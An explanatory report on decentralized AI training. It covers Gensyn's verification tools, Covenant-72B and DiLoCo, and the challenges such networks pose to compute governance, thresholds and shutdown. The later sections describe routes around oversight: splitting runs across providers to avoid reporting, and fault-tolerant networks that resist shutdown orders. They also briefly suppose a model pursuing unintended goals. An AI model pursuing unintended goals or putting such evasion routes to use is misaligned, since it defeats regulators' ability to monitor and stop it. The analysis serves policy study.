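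*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a June 2026 paper by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, proposes a way to use zero-knowledge proofs on frontier models. The trainer would publish hashes during the run, and an auditor would demand proofs only for randomly chosen pieces. The researchers estimate that this would add 2–10% to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model. An earlier estimate for zero-knowledge methods was a factor of about 500,000. The new figure covers the trainer's extra work but not the cost of generating the proofs. Nobody has built the system, and the researchers expect a proof of concept to take about three years.

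Their design suits a known company better than a network of strangers. It relies on equipment that an auditor installs or trusts inside the cluster to record traffic between machines, and it doesn't yet cover training across several data centers. In their tests on eight H100s, making a training run exactly repeatable on the same kind of hardware slowed it by only 1.6–8.2%. Gensyn's RepOps causes a much larger slowdown because its results must also match on laptops, Apple chips and ordinary processors, and partly because its code is less optimized. A network that limited each job to one type of chip could probably check it with much less overhead, but would have to give up some of the openness that Fielding wants.

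### What Gensyn checks today

Gensyn's products mostly check inference, the use of finished models. *Introducing REE*, by Ortega, Decker and Boneville, presents the Reproducible Execution Environment (REE), which covers only inference. REE runs more than 40 open-source models and issues a receipt linking the model, prompt and settings to the output. Another person can check that nobody has altered the receipt, or rerun the job to confirm the result.

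Gensyn's *Introducing Judge* describes Judge, a system that uses Verde and RepOps to check evaluations, in which an AI model grades or decides something. Its first application was a game in which models from RL Swarm bet on the answer to a reasoning problem as evidence appeared, and Judge decided the winner.

Inference is much easier to check than training. A model normally generates one token at a time, but a verifier who already has the whole answer can check all the tokens in a single pass. An evaluation is also short enough that running it twice takes little extra compute.

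Gensyn's main demonstration for training is OPEN-1B, which relies on volunteers to share the work of replaying the run. At the speed Gensyn measured, a single H100 would take about two and a half years to replay all of it. This is an achievement in transparency, but Gensyn trained the model itself, so there was no stranger's training work to check. Gensyn appears to have published no example of Verde settling a dispute over a paid training job on an open network.

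### What the university survey found

The survey by Allen and colleagues attracted attention for their doubts about combining cryptocurrency technology and AI. Jones (2026), in *Crypto Promoters Say Blockchain Is the Future of AI*, reported that they found crypto to have "limited utility" for problems of payment and trust in AI. But in the survey sentence that Jones quotes, the phrase is about using blockchains to tell AI-generated content from human work.

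The survey itself is more moderate. It says the integration of the two fields is at a very early stage, but that some methods of checking AI computations are already usable. Its main criticism of decentralized training is that projects have shown it can work without showing what it costs. They advertise a low price per GPU-hour, when the useful figure is the total cost of a finished job. The survey says small jobs will probably be cheaper on such networks, but leaves open whether large ones will be. The authors are hardly hostile to the industry, which helps fund their research group, and one of the two editors is also chief scientist at a blockchain company.

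The survey contradicts Fielding more directly on bias. It argues that models pick up bias from their data and training methods, so decentralization doesn't remove the source, though it could make training more transparent and give more people a say. But the survey overstates its case when it claims that randomness in most training makes it impossible, even in principle, to check a model against its training process. OPEN-1B, which appeared a few weeks after the survey's August revision, shows that this can be done, though it adds overhead.

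Epoch AI is less worried about trust than about the supply of hardware, and the largest runs so far support that view. Covenant-72B, for instance, used an incentive system called Gauntlet to manage strangers' machines. Developers can evidently train a model with looser checks than Verde's if they accept some risk of bad work. Customers who need to know that every step was correct would have to pay several times the normal cost of training, and few are likely to do so unless computing on these networks is very cheap.

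## Would such networks weaken oversight of AI?

A decentralized network could worry governments if they could not see what it was training or stop it, even if it were too small to rival the largest companies and too expensive for most customers. Much AI policy assumes that governments can monitor and stop frontier training, because it takes an enormous amount of hardware in a few known places.

### Governing AI through its chips

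Compute governance means overseeing AI by tracking or limiting the chips and data centers needed to build it. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues argue for it in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (2024). Anyone can copy data and algorithms, but chips are physical objects that a government can count or withhold. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, which are hard to hide. Very few companies can design these chips or build the machines that make them. A government can therefore use computing power to learn who is training large models, influence who gets the hardware, and enforce rules.

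The same researchers acknowledge that this works less well as better algorithms and hardware reduce the computing needed for a given ability. Some powerful specialized models have never needed much computing to train. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, took fewer than 10^23 operations, less than a quarter of what Covenant-72B used.

They also recommend exempting small-scale computing, partly to protect people's privacy. That is sensible for a single laptop, but the kind of network Fielding describes could consist largely of exempt machines, no matter how much computing power they had in total.

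### The thresholds in force

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOPs. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also put a model trained with less compute in this category if its capabilities justify it.

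California's SB 53, passed in 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total. According to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026), the law requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. New York and Illinois have since passed their own frontier AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

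The EU AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, and its enforcement began on August 2, 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. An amendment this year postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

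Neither law limits how large a model anyone may train. Both put duties on the model's developer. But if thousands of people trained a model together and nobody owned it, it is unclear who would have to write the safety framework or pay the fine.

### More people with capable models

Kryś and colleagues worry that decentralized training will help spread advanced capabilities to many more people, possibly including those with only consumer GPUs. In Gensyn's case, the concern comes from the network's openness. In the 2022 interview that Sunny transcribed, Grieve said the network needed "censorship resistance" and had to work with hardware from any manufacturer. The host asked whether there were limits on the problems a customer could submit. Fielding said there was a technical requirement that the job use gradients, but otherwise "no specific constraints."

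He was describing what the software could handle, not setting a policy on misuse. Suppliers in that design could also choose which tasks to take, but he described no step at which the network itself would reject a dangerous job.

Existing networks are only partly open in this sense. Strangers could contribute hardware to train Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B, but the developers decided what to train. Gensyn's original design would let anyone submit a job, but no network appears to offer that yet for large pretraining runs.

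Post-training may spread capabilities sooner, because it can start from a strong model that someone else has paid to train. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, software scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Producing the answers takes much of the computing, and nodes can do it separately. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 nodes helped post-train an open model with 32 billion parameters in Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 project. The nodes that generated answers used four times as much computing as those that updated the model. The benefit is less clear, since Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from. They add that the cause may be a general weakness in reinforcement learning methods, unrelated to decentralization.

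### A network nobody can shut down

Some AI policy researchers want governments to keep the option of shutting down a model that people are misusing or that pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, already make shutdown harder. But Kryś and colleagues point out that running such a model at scale still takes specialized chips, usually in large data centers whose owners a government can identify. In a true peer-to-peer network, the nodes would coordinate directly, so there might be no obvious person or company to hold responsible.

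Gensyn's use of a blockchain instead of a central company raises this worry most directly, since Grieve wanted access that nobody could turn off. Fault tolerance also makes training harder to stop. Pluralis-8B kept training through 607 departures, so an order removing a few participants probably wouldn't have stopped it.

No training protocol appears to be fully decentralized yet. Gensyn was able to pause RL Swarm and the nodes it hosted. Covenant-72B used at most about 20 powerful servers in any round, and such servers usually sit in data centers whose operators could disconnect them. INTELLECT-1 had to go back to a saved copy when it lost a third of its nodes at once.

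Even a successful order to stop training might come too late to contain the model. With DiLoCo, every node holds a full copy, so any participant can keep the latest version. When a network splits the model, as Pluralis does, a participant with one piece can't run it alone. That offers some protection against theft but doesn't help a government stop the network from running the model.

Moses notes that California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have required developers of the most powerful models to keep the ability to shut them down promptly. In September 2026 Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations on several measures, including kill switches. A network with no one in charge couldn't comply with a shutdown requirement unless its designers had built in a way to stop it.

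A network without a single owner might still be able to block risky training runs. Heim and colleagues discuss a cryptographic "start switch" shared by several parties, who would all have to approve a risky run before it could begin. They call the idea speculative. Participants might also copy the network's software and remove the switch. Gensyn appears not to have proposed anything similar. According to Kryś and colleagues, people in decentralized AI recognize the "no off-switch" problem but have no clear solution.

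### A run that no provider sees whole

Someone trying to avoid a reporting rule could divide a training run among several cloud companies, so that each sees only a smaller job. Kryś and colleagues call this compute structuring. Methods like DiLoCo make it more practical because the parts need to communicate less often, though the researchers are unsure how likely anyone is to try it.

Gensyn's design also divides work among suppliers. Grieve said in 2022 that each task would go to one server but that a model could "break out into multiple tasks," with the software choosing suppliers at random. A supplier might therefore not know how large the whole run was. The largest decentralized runs already divide the work among many owners.

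However, their developers publicized them, and an official could join an open network as easily as anyone else. Someone hiding a training run would have little reason to invite strangers to take part, so this worry applies more to a secretive developer using private hardware than to the public network Fielding proposes.

Kryś and colleagues want cloud companies to share information, and say that work on customer identity checks and workload monitoring is moving too slowly. Rahman argues in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) that regulations must be able to detect and prevent illicit training on scattered hardware. Rahman recommends whistleblowing, chip tracking, forensic accounting, and limits on the memory and computing power of unregistered clusters.

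Epoch AI argues more broadly that decentralized projects limit which models a government can regulate through large data centers. If networks can train models up to a certain size without such a data center, rules enforced this way can reliably cover only larger models. That size is currently far below both legal thresholds, but it will rise as the networks grow.

### How close is the problem?

Covenant-72B, the largest of the published runs, used about 1/20 of the training compute set as the EU threshold and 1/200 of California's. If the compute used in decentralized runs returned to growing 20-fold a year, a run would pass the EU threshold in about a year and California's in less than two. At fivefold growth, a run would pass the EU threshold in about two years and California's in a little over three.

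A network could also reach a threshold by training for longer. In late 2025 Epoch put the effective speed of Templar, the network behind Covenant-72B, at 9 × 10^17 FLOPs per second. At that speed, reaching the EU threshold would take

10^25 ÷ (9 × 10^17) ≈ 1.1 × 10^7 seconds, or about 129 days.

The speed looks too high, because it implies that Covenant-72B was trained in only six days, faster than its roughly 160 chips could have trained it. But even at a fifth of that speed, the network would pass the threshold in under two years. The resulting model might be far from the frontier and still fall under the law.

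Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* (2025) gives less cause for concern. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, told the publication that only about a dozen companies own enough data center capacity for frontier training, even across several sites. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases. This is a good argument about companies that train across their own data centers, but it has little bearing on networks of strangers' computers. On those networks, the article quotes Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, who thought the internet was too slow and unreliable for frontier runs. Epoch's later review doesn't support this view.

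Transformer adds that reinforcement learning could make decentralized training more practical, because it needs less communication between chips. California's law includes the computing used for reinforcement learning in its total, but a regulator still has to find out that it took place.

The policy analyst Dean Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* (2024) that compute thresholds were already brittle. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more small developers. If lawmakers raise it, they miss smaller models that have caught up with older large ones. Ball noted that some models with 8 billion parameters matched the original GPT-4 on key benchmarks within 18 months of its release. OpenAI's o1 also improved its answers by reasoning for longer, which a measure of training computation doesn't capture. Ball thought decentralized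 training would weaken thresholds further, but considered it unlikely that a volunteer network like Folding@home would emerge for frontier AI.

Recent evidence supports Ball on thresholds. Kaplan (2026) reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released this year with less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. California's 10^26 threshold therefore misses some frontier models even when a well-known company trains them in its own data centers. backslashN (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, argues in *backslashN's Shortform* that this is bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, because unmonitored hardware could soon be enough to train dangerous models.

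It also means that some frontier training runs were less than 200 times larger than Covenant-72B's, while Grok 4's was a thousand times larger. To close the smaller gap, a network would need training methods as efficient as Anthropic's as well as more chips.

Export controls on chips should keep much of their value. Kryś and colleagues stress that the new methods change how developers can use computing power without reducing how much they need, so whoever has the most good chips keeps an advantage. But DiLoCo could partly defeat one proposed control. Heim and colleagues suggested exporting chips that could form fast connections with only a few others, to stop buyers from assembling large clusters, but DiLoCo can link small groups of chips over slow connections. Kryś and colleagues suggest paying more attention to the equipment that connects chips within a node and to the speed of the chips'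 memory.

### The comparison with open-weight models

Kryś and colleagues recommend judging decentralized AI by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond what people can already do. That risk seems small at present. Covenant-72B performs roughly as well as an open model from 2023, and companies have released much stronger open models since. Someone who wanted a powerful model to do harm would do much better to download a recent one, such as Kimi from the Chinese company Moonshot, than to organize a training network.

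The comparison could change if companies stopped releasing their best weights. They are free to stop, and governments can pressure them to because each model has an identifiable owner. A network could keep producing open models after that. Decentralized training is therefore more significant as a future alternative to corporate releases than as a source of dangerous models today.

People who can't afford a data center could also use these networks to improve existing open models together or to pool hardware to run them. Pooling would remove the need for expensive centralized hardware, which Kryś and colleagues say is still a check on open weights.

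### What critics concede

The researchers who raise these worries also see benefits. Kryś and colleagues write that cheap, collectively owned models could protect people and countries from losing economic and political power to a few AI providers. Decentralized training could also use private data, such as conversations or recordings from cars, without its owners handing it over. Countries could cooperate on a model while each kept its data within its borders.

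Compute governance has dangers of its own. Heim and colleagues warn that intrusive forms could infringe on civil liberties and entrench authoritarian regimes, and that central control over computing invites abuse by companies and officials. A network that resists shutdown could protect dissidents from an authoritarian government.

These benefits also depend on the network's scale and on who supplies the hardware. A network large enough to weaken the big companies' hold on AI would probably also be large enough to concern regulators. If twenty owners of expensive servers supplied the hardware, control would be less concentrated than in a single company, but most people would still have no part in it.

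Gensyn's work on verification could help regulators, who might one day ask large companies for the kind of evidence that OPEN-1B provides. Apart from cost, the method's main limit is that it only works on training that somebody has disclosed.

### What Fielding and Gensyn have said

Fielding came closest to answering these objections in 2022, when he argued for openly trained shared models, free of any one company's bias. He imagined people finding a model through its fingerprint on the blockchain and continuing to train it on their own data. That would give them an alternative to a few companies' models, but it would also let anyone remove a model's safeguards through further training.

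Both founders appeared on *Computational Liberty And The Future of AI* (2023), a podcast episode from the investment firm Edenblock. The show notes list as a takeaway that regulation is increasing bias and inequality in AI, but they don't attribute the claim to Fielding or Grieve, so it is only weak evidence of what either believes. Expensive rules can favor large companies that can afford to comply, so the claim has some logic, but a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOPs exempts nearly every small developer.

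Jeff Amico, Gensyn's chief operating officer, debated AI regulation with Justin Hendrix of Tech Policy Press on the podcast The People's AI, in the episode *A (Respectful) Debate on AI Policy, w/ Justin Hendrix and Jeff Amico* (2025). Gensyn sponsored that season of the podcast. The two discussed whether to regulate models, data or applications, and the risks of open-source AI. The episode description includes the phrase "the myth of technological containment," which suggests skepticism about controls, but doesn't attribute it to Amico.

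Fielding appears to have made no published statement on shutting down a dangerous training run, preventing misuse of a network or applying compute thresholds to one, though he may have discussed these topics in podcasts that have no transcript.
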